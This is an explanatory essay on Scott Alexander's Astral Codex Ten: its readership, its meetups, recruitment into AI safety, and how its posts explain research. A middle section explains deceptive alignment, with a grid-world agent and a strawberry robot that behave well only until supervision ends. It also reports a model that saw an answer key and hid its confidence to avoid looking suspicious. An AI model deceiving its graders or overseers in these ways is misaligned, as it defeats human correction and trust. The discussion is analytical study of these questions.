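# Astral Codex Ten and the spread of AI safety ideas

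## What the blog is and who reads it

Astral Codex Ten (ACX) is a blog by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He launched it in January 2021 as the successor to Slate Star Codex (SSC), which he wrote from February 2013 to June 2020 and which is still online as an archive. He covers psychiatry, medicine, philosophy, politics and the future of technology, and many of his posts are long reviews of books or of the scientific literature on a question. He has also written about artificial intelligence for more than a decade, and he has argued that research into its dangers matters. His admirers credit him with bringing many people to that subject. How much credit he deserves depends partly on how many people read him and who they are.

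*AI safety* is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, above all the loss of human control over very capable ones. *Alignment* is the part of AI safety concerned with making an AI system's goals match what people intend, which is hard even in simple cases. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Links for August 2026* (2026) repeats an example from a list compiled by researchers at DeepMind, in which designers rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball. The robot learned to get to the ball and vibrate against it as fast as possible, which earned the reward but wasn't what the designers wanted. Alignment researchers worry that the same gap between what people ask for and what they want will matter far more in a system that can plan and act in the world.

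Alexander's blog also has close ties to two overlapping movements. The *rationalist community* formed around his blog and LessWrong, a forum that the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Members of the community care about reasoning well, and many worry about AI. *Effective altruism* (EA) aims to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and AI risk is one of its main causes.

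### From LessWrong to Substack

Alexander wrote online for years before he had a blog of his own. *Small posts*, by the LessWrong user DirectedEvolution (2026), examines the public journal Alexander kept from 2006 to 2013 on LiveJournal, an early blogging site. DirectedEvolution read part of the journal and also used a web scraper and an AI coding tool to study it. The early entries are mostly short and personal (family events, travel, frustrations, a few logic puzzles), and Alexander wrote three to five a week for friends who left goofy comments. Around 2009 he came across LessWrong, and his topics and format changed. In 2012 he began posting daily, and his essays from then on are structured much like his mature work.

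This is one admirer's reading of an archive, but if the dates are right, LessWrong influenced Alexander's views on AI before he influenced anyone else's. Much of the early writing on AI risk appeared on that forum, where he contributed under the name Yvain, according to *Scott Alexander*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He probably first read the arguments there.

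Scott Alexander opened Slate Star Codex in February 2013. The title is a near-anagram of his name, missing an "n"; "Astral Codex Ten" is an exact one. In June 2020 he took the blog down because, he said, a New York Times reporter intended to publish his full name. Since January 2021 he has published on Substack, a newsletter platform. Paid subscribers get a few extra posts, but he keeps everything he considers important free.

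Alexander also runs a book review contest on the blog, and readers hold meetups in many cities. In November 2021 he announced ACX Grants, a program to give away $250,000 in small grants with little paperwork. Outside funders raised the total to $1.3 million, and by late December he had reviewed 656 applications and funded 38 of them. This suggests that the readership already included people with projects and people with money.

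AI is a large subject on the blog, but it is one of many. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists the posts from January to about the middle of April 2026. Excluding announcements and open threads (posts that exist only for reader discussion), there are about 35 essays. Judging by their titles, about ten concern AI, including "Every Debate On Pausing AI" and "Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species." Others cover crime rates, the creator of *Dilbert*, John Rawls and a Buddhist sun miracle. The sample is small, and early 2026 was a busy time for AI news, so the share may well have been lower in earlier years.

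The blog's mix of topics matters for the spread of ideas because it brings essays about AI to people who subscribed for other reasons. Subscribers to a newsletter about AI risk are usually interested in the subject already, but someone who subscribed to Alexander for the crime statistics also received an essay about AI every week or two that spring.

### How many subscribers

In August 2026 Astral Codex Ten had about 125,000 subscribers on Substack and ranked third among the platform's science bestsellers, according to Slime Mold Time Mold, an admirer who was arguing for funding the blog's meetups. Alexander's own numbers suggest that the subscriber figure is about right. In *Subscrive Drive 2024 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2024), his yearly appeal for paying readers, he reported gaining about 20,000 unpaid subscribers a year. Five and a half years at that rate comes to 110,000, and he also had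 a burst of sign-ups at the start.

Paying readers are a much smaller group, and their number has fallen rather than grown. In the same appeal, Alexander reported a net loss of about 500 paid subscribers over the year and said he was losing roughly 10% annually. Those figures imply about 5,000 paid subscribers at the time. A year later, in *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2025), he wrote that the number had fallen every year since 2022 but seemed to be levelling out.

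The number of paid subscribers mostly reflects how many people want to support Alexander and remember to, so the drop does not indicate a decline in interest. The free posts include nearly everything, and people who stop paying can keep reading as before. Alexander attributed much of the loss to early supporters who left after the first year or whose credit cards expired. He had also asked Substack to remove its usual pop-ups urging readers to subscribe.

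Even the larger number is only a rough count of readers. Some subscribers never open the emails, and other people read regularly without subscribing. On the day of the first ACX post, one commenter in the LessWrong thread *This was a triumph I'm making a note here, huge success* was already following the new blog through a feed reader. According to the same thread, LessWrong had automatically republished SSC posts that Alexander tagged. A Substack total would not include people who read him there.

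### Who answers the reader survey

The best source on who reads the blog is the survey that Alexander posts every year. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 participants, and Alexander released the answers of the roughly 5,500 who agreed to share them. The listing for early 2026 contains no newer reader survey, so this one appears to be the most recent.

In his write-up, Alexander reported the answers he found interesting, without a breakdown by occupation, country or view of AI risk. These answers give some idea of his readers' politics. Only 7.4% gave Donald Trump a favourable rating (4 or 5 on a five-point scale), up from 4.3% the year before. They were lenient on crime, with 86% wanting no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

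Slime Mold Time Mold analyzed the public data from 5,593 respondents and found that 7.3%, or about 400 people, listed their work as "Computers (AI)", a category separate from practical computing jobs such as programming and from other academic computer science. The category is broad and could include both researchers at leading laboratories and engineers adding chatbots to shopping sites. It also found that 9.7% had changed careers to work in AI safety or were seriously considering it.

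Slime Mold Time Mold applies the 9.7% figure to all 125,000 subscribers and suggests that perhaps 12,000 people have changed or seriously considered changing careers because of the blog. This assumes that the rate also holds for the other 120,000 subscribers, whom the figure doesn't cover.

Alexander recruits survey respondents through a post on the blog itself, which favors devoted readers over casual ones. His post *Take the 2025 ACX Survey* estimated that the questions would take 20 to 30 minutes, set a closing date of about January 5, and offered a draw for five free one-year subscriptions. Casual readers were less likely to see the post in time or to spend half an hour on a survey for almost no reward. Respondents amounted to about one in twenty of the later subscriber total, and they were unusually engaged for newsletter subscribers. About a quarter had been to a meetup, and just over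 half said that reading ACX had led them to give more to charity or to give more effectively.

The same multiplication gives an implausible result for the career figures. Slime Mold Time Mold counts 275 respondents as having moved into AI safety, which would scale up to more than 6,000 people. But the same post cites a 2025 analysis that put the whole field at around 650 full-time workers, so the scaled figure is over nine times too large. Definitions of "working in AI safety" vary, and some of the respondents who moved may be students or part-timers, but that can't plausibly explain a gap of this size. It is sounder to leave the numbers unscaled. Several hundred readers reported that they work in AI, and several hundred reported that they had moved or might move into AI safety. The survey can't show how common either is among the people who didn't answer.

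Alexander ran into a version of this problem. He noted in the Astral Codex Ten survey results that whenever he writes about crime, the comment section seems full of people demanding tougher punishment, and the leniency of the survey answers surprised him. Those commenters were a loud minority of the survey-takers. The survey-takers are a minority of the subscribers, and there is no reason to assume that they represent subscribers any better than the commenters represented survey-takers.

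Small percentages in the survey can also be partly noise. In 2013 Alexander coined the phrase "Lizardman's Constant" for the share of poll answers, about 4% by his estimate, that people give out of carelessness or mischief. Volunteers who complete a half-hour questionnaire are probably more sincere than people who get a call from a pollster. But 1.3% of them chose death for a ten-time shoplifter, and a figure like 7.3% is close enough to that kind of noise that its decimal place doesn't mean much.

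One result in the survey bears directly on persuasion. Before the 2024 election, some American readers had access to a voting guide for their city. Among those who voted and had a guide available, about 50% said it changed their vote, 30% said it did not convince them and 20% had not known about it. Alexander estimated that the guides changed about 500 votes in total. These are self-reports from the same devoted group, so they probably overstate the guides' influence. They still give some evidence of whether reading something changed what people did, and his write-up has nothing equivalent for beliefs about AI.

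### Readers in technology and AI research

People most often say that the blog's audience may be modest in size but includes the right people. The best-known evidence is a February 2021 New York Times report that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, considered the blog essential reading among "the people inventing the future" in the technology industry. This is good evidence that Altman knew and valued the blog and some evidence that his circle read it, but weak evidence that it influenced their views on AI safety. The blog covers dozens of subjects, and a reader can enjoy Alexander's writing on psychiatry while thinking he is wrong about AI, or agree with him about AI and still work on building it.

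The 2020 petition shows the same limitation more clearly. When Alexander took Slate Star Codex down, supporters petitioned the New York Times not to print his name, and Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported in The New Yorker that July that more than 6,000 people had signed within days. They included the psychologists Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt, the philosopher Peter Singer, the economist Scott Sumner and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The petition shows that his readers included well-known academics who were willing to defend him publicly, but they were endorsing a writer's wish to keep his surname out of a newspaper. Pinker, for example, signed although he is a prominent sceptic of the idea that AI threatens human survival.

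More recently, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) listed Alexander on a panel of 14 "alignment researchers" who had answered its questions before the public did. Alexander is a psychiatrist by training, though by then he had also co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. So at least some people in the field now count him as a participant in its debates as well as a populariser. Again, this shows only recognition, and the researchers who recognise him presumably already held their views on alignment.

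Testimony from inside the AI laboratories would be stronger, ideally from researchers who could name the post that changed their minds and say what they did next. Slime Mold Time Mold comes closest with the case of Drake Thomas, who attended a large annual rationalist gathering on the American East Coast and later worked for Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. The account is second-hand, doesn't show that the gathering led to the job, and mentions no particular post by Alexander. Slime Mold Time Mold also invites readers who doubt the blog's importance to visit their local AI safety organisation and ask how many people there read ACX or have ever gone to one of its meetups. Most of them might well have done so, but the same few hundred people in this field share forums, parties and employers, so nearly everyone may read the blog, including those who would have ended up in the job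 without it.

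## How the posts explain AI safety research

Alexander writes about AI for readers who subscribed for his posts on psychiatry or crime, most of whom have probably never read a machine learning paper. He tends to start from something familiar, such as a fish farm or a sex drive, and work toward the technical claim. This method has drawbacks, which are easiest to see by comparing his posts with the original research.

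### Two early essays

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which is mostly not about AI, Alexander uses Moloch, a demon in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", as a name for situations in which people who each follow their own incentives all end up worse off. In one example, a thousand farmers raise fish in the same lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody earns anything. If every farmer runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, the water stays clean and each earns $700. Then one farmer switches off his filter and earns $999, while the others drop to $699 and have the same reason to switch off theirs.

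The essay turns to AI late, after a reader has already accepted its logic in a string of ordinary cases. Competitors may rush to build very capable AI even if all of them would prefer to go slowly. A superintelligence with the wrong values could make the damage permanent, while one with good values might be powerful enough to end such traps. The ordinary cases don't settle whether the logic holds for AI, though, since real fishing communities often do agree on rules and enforce them.

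The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) is more direct. Alexander makes his case by answering a sceptic, who asks why a machine would be hostile if nobody built it to be, and why its owners couldn't just switch it off. Readers can go straight to the objection they hold. Alexander chose and worded the objections himself, which helps his case.

### Deceptive alignment, from paper to post

Deceptive alignment is the idea that an AI system might behave well in training only because it has a different goal and is waiting to pursue it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, built up to this idea through a series of definitions. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Producing a useful result isn't enough.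 A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because only its designer did any searching.

Training a neural network is also a search. An algorithm, usually gradient descent, adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps that improve its score. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the *base optimizer* and its scoring criterion the *base objective*. If the finished network runs a search of its own, for instance by comparing plans, it is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" being the opposite of "meta"), and it ranks plans by a *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, not something programmers write.

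Alignment can therefore fail in two places. *Outer alignment* means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. The paper illustrates a failure of inner alignment with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards, so nobody can tell which one the agent has learned until it faces blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

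The paper explains deception with an example on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. The programmers can modify the agent only after each of the first two rounds. If it heads for B in the first round, they change its objective to A, and it has reached B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the other three. An agent that knows this does better by pretending to pursue A until training ends, though pretending would gain it nothing if training never ended.

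The paper lists three conditions for this to happen. The agent's objective must extend past the next modification, it must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. The paper adds that showing these conditions are possible does not show they are likely.

Alexander's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) began as an explanation of a meme on the subject that Yudkowsky had retweeted. Alexander goes through the meme line by line, with the Hubinger paper as his main source, but first spends several paragraphs on evolution. An insect that mates with anything bearing a red dot is executing a reflex, much as a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs does. Alexander is a mesa-optimizer relative to evolution because he can get hungry and work out that there is cheese in the fridge. His drives are only stand-ins for spreading his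 genes, which is why contraception could separate sex from reproduction.

Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example, but Alexander makes more use of it. They argue, for instance, that training may find stand-in goals first because a fully aligned goal needs extra machinery, which is useful only once other parts are in place. Alexander explains this by saying that evolution couldn't have given a reptile the goal of spreading its alleles, because a reptile can't understand what an allele is. The paper also distinguishes a system that has adopted the base objective from one that merely knows about it. Here Alexander uses an example that readers can check against their own experience. He knows why evolution gave him a sex drive, but knowing this hasn't changed what he wants.

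He replaces the maze and the grid with a strawberry-picking robot. It trains on sunny days, when the metal bucket is the brightest thing nearby, and learns to throw strawberries at whatever is brightest. At night it throws them at a streetlight. If the robot is only a bundle of reflexes, its programmers can test it at night, see the mistake and train it away. If it is a mesa-optimizer, it may reason that throwing a strawberry at the streetlight now would get it retrained, and so use the bucket until the humans stop watching.

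This is much easier to remember than the grid, partly because Alexander writes out the robot's reasoning as an inner monologue. But the robot in the monologue already meets all three of the paper's conditions. It cares about future strawberries, knows about retraining and expects supervision to end, and a reader could easily miss that each of these might be false. Alexander does discuss the first condition. One proposed safeguard is to grade the robot only on its first hour of work, so that training never rewards longer plans. He again argues from evolution, replying that people plan for posterity even though evolution can't reward anyone after death.

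Hubinger and colleagues were more careful than Alexander in comparing evolution to AI training. They wrote in a footnote that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny", a warning Alexander leaves out. Evolution illustrates well how a goal can miss its target, but it is a poor illustration of deception because, as Alexander says, evolution got one chance to set his values, whereas programmers can keep correcting a network throughout training. The agent on the grid pretends only because of that threat of correction.

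Alexander also misapplies the paper's terms. He compares gaming a reward to teachers who teach to the test, and calls real learning the base objective. But if a school system pays for test scores, then scores are the base objective in the paper's sense, and learning is what the designers intended. Teaching to the test is then an outer alignment failure, though the post is mainly about inner alignment failures. Alexander defines both terms correctly near the end, and the mistake probably matters little to most readers, but someone applying the terms to a new case could get them backwards.

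In 2022, Scott Alexander told readers that no full mesa-optimizers existed as far as anyone knew. *The Story So Far*, his 2026 review of research into what happens inside AI models, describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, came across the answer key and gave the correct answer with low confidence. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into English indicated that the model thought high confidence would "look suspicious". This is some evidence that a model can hide what it knows from its graders, but it falls short of deceptive alignment, which also requires a goal that the model is protecting from training.

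### A feature for God

That translation tool comes from *interpretability*, the attempt to understand what a network is doing by examining its internal activity. Alexander had introduced many readers to the field with *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, his 2023 post on a paper by Anthropic researchers. In a disclaimer at the top, he warns that he might "just barely, sort of understand this".

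Researchers had hoped to find single neurons that stood for single concepts, but they found messier ones, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Alexander presents *superposition* as the explanation. A network with 1,000 neurons could hold at most 1,000 concepts if each concept had its own neuron, so it stores concepts as patterns across several neurons and fits in many more. In his illustration, two neurons hold five concepts. The first neuron at half strength with the second silent means "dog", and the first at full strength with the second at half means "apple". Concepts stored this way can interfere with each other, because two active together can look like a third.

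Researchers call such a concept a *feature*. The Anthropic team trained a small text-predicting network with 512 neurons, then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to describe the first one's activity as a much longer list of features. The list had about 2,000 to 100,000 features, depending on the experiment, according to Alexander. Feature 2663 represented God. When it was active, the network became more likely to continue with "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla", and Alexander suggests that the network was too small to represent God and Godzilla separately. The team also compared the features of two separately trained networks. The median correlation between a feature in one and its closest match in the other was 0.72, so the features were not just an accident of one training run.

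The Godzilla example explains superposition better than most definitions do. Alexander also reported the researchers' main worry, which was how much computation the method would take. For a single layer of 10,000 neurons, a list of features 100 times as long has a million entries. Connecting each neuron to each feature and back again takes about 20 billion numbers, and a large model has many layers. But he titled his discussion of what came next "I Have Seen The Soul Of The AI, And It Is Good", and the result didn't hold up that well.

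*The Story So Far* reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text or to unrelated text. It says that, as of late 2026, researchers have newer tools that catch some misbehaviour inside large models, but that these are "not a solution anyone should rely on".

### Forecasting AGI from computing power

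Alexander's posts on *biological anchors* allow a stricter test, because he explained a forecast in 2022 and returned to it four years later. The method estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human brain, then when somebody could afford that much. Simpler versions go back decades. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra wrote a far more detailed version in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Alexander thought probably held most of the money in AI safety.

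In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander explains Cotra's 169-page report step by step. The brain has about 10^15 synapses (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). Each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as roughly one arithmetic operation, so the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Cotra assumed that an AI would need ten times as many. Training takes vastly more computation than running the finished system, and the amount depends on how long the AI must wait to learn whether it did well. For waits of minutes, hours and years, she estimated 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 operations. She also made three stranger estimates, based on the computation in a human childhood (10^24), the computation in all of animal evolution (10^41), and the size of the genome (10^33).

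A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so a training run of 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra then projected when better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets might allow a company or government to afford one. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. "Transformative" meant a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

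Alexander explained Cotra's forecast faithfully and was open about what puzzled him. He was amused that the evolution anchor treats every animal as a nematode worm, and nervous that such rough methods kept producing dates near 2050. When he put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This made the forecast look more robust than it was, because he had assumed faster algorithmic progress but slower chip improvement and smaller budgets, and these changes partly cancelled out.

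The rate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the most important number in Cotra's forecast. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, posted in February 2026, Alexander reports that she had assumed training would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Efficiency was doubling roughly every seven and a half months, while she had expected each doubling to take more than two and a half years. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and had then assumed slower progress for harder problems. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard problems, which still have more room for improvement.

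Alexander says effective computing power was expected to grow 3.6 times a year but actually grew 10.7 times a year, and that the forecast required about a trillionfold increase. That would take about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. The real models are more complicated, but this calculation shows how one growth rate could affect the forecast more than all the debate about brains and worms.

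He adds that correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast very close, which is somewhat generous. His evidence is a recalculation by John Crox, who put recent data into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model and got 2030. Updated growth rates alone moved Crox's date only to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation by almost four orders of magnitude, and the anchors were supposed to estimate that requirement.

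A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, soon found another problem, which Alexander publicised in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged how far AI lagged behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same results twenty years earlier or later, so they revealed little about the algorithms of 2020. Alexander asked, "did we all just miss this?" He had described such comparisons in 2022 without raising the objection.

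In his 2022 explainer, Alexander reported the image recognition paper and Cotra's adjustment to it, so readers could question the weak number. The blogger Nostalgebraist did so at the time, and Alexander gives him credit. Most readers, however, could not tell which of a dozen odd assumptions would prove wrong. Alexander's clear and accurate explanation gave them Cotra's mistake along with her reasoning. He later published a detailed correction, but for four years readers had a median date that now looks about twenty years too late.

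### Alexander's own numbers

In June 2026, after someone misread his views, Alexander listed them in *My AI Opinions*. For most entries, he states a probability and then the arguments on each side, often after defining a term. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His basic argument is that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been growing exponentially. AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up its own development. It could come later if computing power runs short, or if AI can't learn continuously as human workers do.

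The entries on risk need some arithmetic. Alexander defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees "an additional 30% chance" of some other permanent loss, for example because AI serves an abhorrent regime or a war breaks out on the way to superintelligence. The "if" suggests that the 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of cases:

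0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

A reader who took "additional" to mean 30 percentage points would get 50%. Alexander doesn't state either total. Later in the post he gives his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, as 20%, which matches only the first figure. Quoting that number as his estimate of everything that could go permanently wrong leaves out more than half of the total.

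His other figures are compatible with 44% but don't confirm it. He gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to its inhabitants, and in half of those cases it would also look like utopia to people today. If the 44% and the 40% didn't overlap, they would leave 16% for everything else, but they could overlap, since a population kept happy with entertainment might also have permanently lost its potential. The 44% also assumes that AI passes the point of no return, which on his dates might not happen this century.

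Alexander's estimate for a pause is harder to reconcile with his 20% risk estimate. He sees a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger completely, his risk estimate would fall to 12%. He keeps it at 20%, partly because a pause may only delay the danger and partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that would have been safer anyway. He concedes that he may be guilty of "over-attachment to a certain number with socially useful properties", such as not sounding too high or too low.

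That unusually frank admission is a reason to treat the 20% as a rough position rather than a measurement. The format can hide how rough an estimate is, because every number looks equally solid. The same post gives a 66% chance that the arrival of superintelligence is closely connected with the universe being a simulation. The arguments under each number are a better guide to how far to trust it, and there Alexander is often blunt about his limits. He writes that he is more optimistic about alignment than most people who work on AI safety, probably because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

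## Meetups, recruitment and reach into government

Readers of Astral Codex Ten meet in cities around the world, where they can discuss their doubts about Alexander's arguments in person. At least one group of recruiters has toured these meetups looking for people to draw into effective altruism and AI safety. A scenario Alexander wrote with a team of forecasters has reached the White House.

### How Meetups Everywhere works

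Many cities have ACX groups that meet all year, but Alexander found that many interested readers don't try one until he makes a big deal of it on the blog. He now does so twice a year, as he explains in *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026). Each round starts with a call for volunteers, who fill out a form with a place, a time and a contact address. The form also asks how excited they are to host, which helps when two people volunteer in the same city. In *Fall Meetups Everywhere*, one of the autumn calls, the form closes on August 23, the list of meetups goes up about a day later, and the meetups take place in September and October.

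Skyler, a coordinator with the title Meetups Czar, collects the entries in a spreadsheet. He runs two small programs on it, one of which produces the text for Alexander's post. He also advises new organizers and reimburses groups that need it. The LessWrong team puts the meetups on a map and creates an event page for any organizer who hasn't made one. A reader who looks up the local meetup may land on LessWrong and come across its posts about AI risk.

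Alexander also tries to reassure shy readers in the announcement, *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026). He writes, "If you're reading this, you're invited," and extends the invitation to people who hate the blog. The reassurance seems to work. In *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (2019), he reports that person after person told him they had come only because of a similar sentence he used that year.

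The first round of meetups, in spring 2017, took in 65 cities in 16 countries, according to the analysis *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*. *Meetups Everywhere 2021* lists 170 cities, including Lusk, Wyoming (population 1,526). The total rose to 205 in 2022 and fell to 183 in *Meetups Everywhere 2023*. It was still just over 180 in *Meetups Everywhere 2025* and in spring 2026, although the blog had kept gaining subscribers.

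Each city on the list has a volunteer organizer, but may not end up with a meetup. In spring 2026 the Baghdad organizer asked people to contact him first, because he had tried a few times before and nobody had come. The Beijing organizer didn't know whether the city had any readers.

The best attendance data come from the 2019 round. Volunteers planned 111 meetups and confirmed that 81 took place. Alexander didn't know what became of the other 30. In total 1,476 people came, or about 18 per confirmed meetup, but Boston (140), New York (120) and Berkeley (105) accounted for a quarter of them. About fifty of the meetups drew ten people or fewer, including Medellín with one and Montreal with none.

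Alexander estimated that meetups in that round drew about 2.3 times their usual attendance. Those he visited on his tour of the United States that autumn drew 6.1 times their usual numbers, while the rest drew 1.6 times. Much of the increase therefore came from people who wanted to meet him, and the blog announcement alone had a smaller effect. These ratios are rough because many organizers had only a vague idea of their normal turnout.

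It is less clear how many newcomers stayed. Organizers reported 339 new names on mailing lists, and in the 40 cities with usable data, the new names averaged 77% of the group's previous regular attendance. Alexander thought this "implausibly large" as a measure of lasting growth, and the 2017 round supports his doubt. Two established groups tracked their new members that year, and at most 17% came to the next meeting. If the people who signed up in 2019 had returned at that rate, fewer than 60 of the 339 would have come back. This estimate relies on only two groups, and the true number may be higher because people who leave an email address are probably keener than the average newcomer.

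### From meetup to recruitment

Most meetups are not about AI. In 2017 people talked mainly in small groups, and AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) came up alongside politics, programming and book recommendations. Organizers only occasionally choose the subject in advance, as in Copenhagen in spring 2026, where the theme was existential risk from AI.

The attendees are also less committed to the surrounding movements than an outsider might expect. In the blog's 2017 reader survey, half of respondents said they did not identify with LessWrong, and 54% said the same of effective altruism. One organizer worried that rationalists with a shared background would dominate the conversation and put off newer fans. The meetups still appeal to recruiters, because many of the people there like Alexander's writing and haven't yet joined either movement.

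Some local groups grow out of the ACX Meetups Everywhere rounds. *Consider participating in ACX Meetups Everywhere*, a post on the EA Forum, drew on interviews with organizers of many effective altruist, rationalist and ACX groups and found that these rounds were often when a group got off the ground, because enough people came for the first time. In Hobart, Tasmania, the organizer of the 2026 meetup planned to combine it with the local effective altruism group, which had grown out of an earlier ACX meetup. Another organizer commented on the EA Forum post that the rounds had helped with recruiting people interested in effective altruism, but called this an anecdote with a sample of one.

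The most deliberate attempt at recruitment came during Alexander's 2019 tour, when Buck Shlegeris spent five days leading a group of effective altruists to Slate Star Codex meetups and effective altruism groups along the East Coast. Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization in Berkeley, and split his time between technical research and recruitment. He selected participants for MIRI's workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, and he managed grants that let people study machine learning for three months to move into AI safety. He could therefore direct promising people he met at meetups straight to a workshop or a grant.

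Shlegeris set out his aims in *EA residencies as outreach activity* (2019). He wanted to meet promising people at the meetups and move them into effective altruism's "recruiting pipeline". He also wanted to spend a few hours with newcomers, including people who were excited about AI safety but knew little about it, and to offer encouragement to committed people who were still doing PhDs or earning money so they could donate it. Alexander knew all of this and told his readers about the recruiting in his own account of the tour.

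Shlegeris also had a theory of why talking would persuade people when reading had not. He argued that smart people who reject the idea that AI could threaten human survival are often relying on something true that the arguments they have read didn't address. An essay that answered every such objection would be impossibly long, but someone who knows the subject can answer the one objection a particular person has. The theory is plausible, and it would mean that even a post like Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* can't answer every reader's objections.

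Shlegeris wrote that his predictions "mostly matched my impressions of what happened", but he did not say how many people he met or how many later took a job, a grant or a place at a workshop. He thought the tour's format was inefficient because his group spent less than a day in each city and missed anyone who was busy. He suggested that effective altruists try working remotely from a city for a few weeks and meeting people in the evenings. The tour is good evidence that an AI safety organization's recruiter thought the blog's readers were worth five days of his time, but nobody has published evidence that it produced any AI safety researchers.

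Alexander also supports some people directly through ACX Grants, his small-grants program, which funds AI safety among many other causes. Because applicants already have a project in mind, the grants show that he can help such work but provide little evidence of whether his posts inspired it.

### What people say brought them in

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, regularly surveys effective altruists and asks where they first heard of the movement. The blog ranked fourth in 2017. About 5% of respondents named it in 2018 and 6.8% in 2019. Its share had fallen to 4.4% by *EA Survey 2022*, but almost doubled to 8.4% in the 2024 survey, behind personal contacts (17.9%) and the career advice organization 80,000 Hours (15.8%). The blog did better on a second question, about what had been important in getting people involved. Respondents could choose several answers, and 25.4% of those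 who chose any included ACX.

The apparent jump in 2024 may be largely due to who took the survey. The blog had advertised it, and 14.6% of respondents arrived from there. When Rethink Priorities left those people out, the share who first heard of effective altruism from the blog fell from 8.4% to 4.6%, and the share who called the blog important fell from 25.4% to 16.8%. But leaving them out removes some real influence along with the bias, because people whom the blog introduced to the movement are also more likely to follow its link to the survey. The blog was probably the first source for about one in twenty to one in twelve respondents, and a useful influence on perhaps a fifth.

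The blog also seems better at introducing people to effective altruism than at drawing them in deeply. Among less engaged respondents, 11.9% first heard of it there, compared with 5.4% of the highly engaged. Highly engaged respondents were more likely than the less engaged to have first heard of it through personal contacts or local groups. This fits the idea that a post can make someone curious, while friends and colleagues are more likely to turn that interest into a career, though it might only mean that casual members are more likely to read blogs.

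Effective altruism covers global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI, so these surveys are only indirect evidence about AI safety. A survey that Open Philanthropy ran in autumn 2020 is more direct. It questioned 217 people whom the foundation's staff and advisers expected to have especially valuable careers. Most of them worked on or were interested in *longtermist* causes, which put special weight on the distant future and prominently include AI risk. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, read their accounts of how they first encountered the ideas of effective altruism or related ones such as rationality, and sorted the accounts by source.

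Rose was surprised that even classes at school or university had introduced more people than Slate Star Codex had. Classes accounted for 4% of respondents, or about nine people, so the blog can have introduced only a handful. The exact ranking deserves little weight, because a difference of two or three people could change it. Still, the blog was rarely the starting point for the people a major funder considered most promising.

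Respondents also said what had most increased the good they expected to do. The sources that scored well on every measure included 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. LessWrong was in a second tier. Rose doesn't mention Alexander's blog in either group, but he withheld the full ranking, so its rank is unknown.

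All these results depend on people's memories of what influenced them. Someone who names the blog probably did read it at an important time, but can't say what would have happened without it. A programmer who found AI safety through Alexander in 2016 might have found it through Bostrom's book a year later. The surveys also mostly miss people who read the same arguments and were put off, since they have no reason to answer a questionnaire for effective altruists. Rose warned that his data came mainly from success stories.

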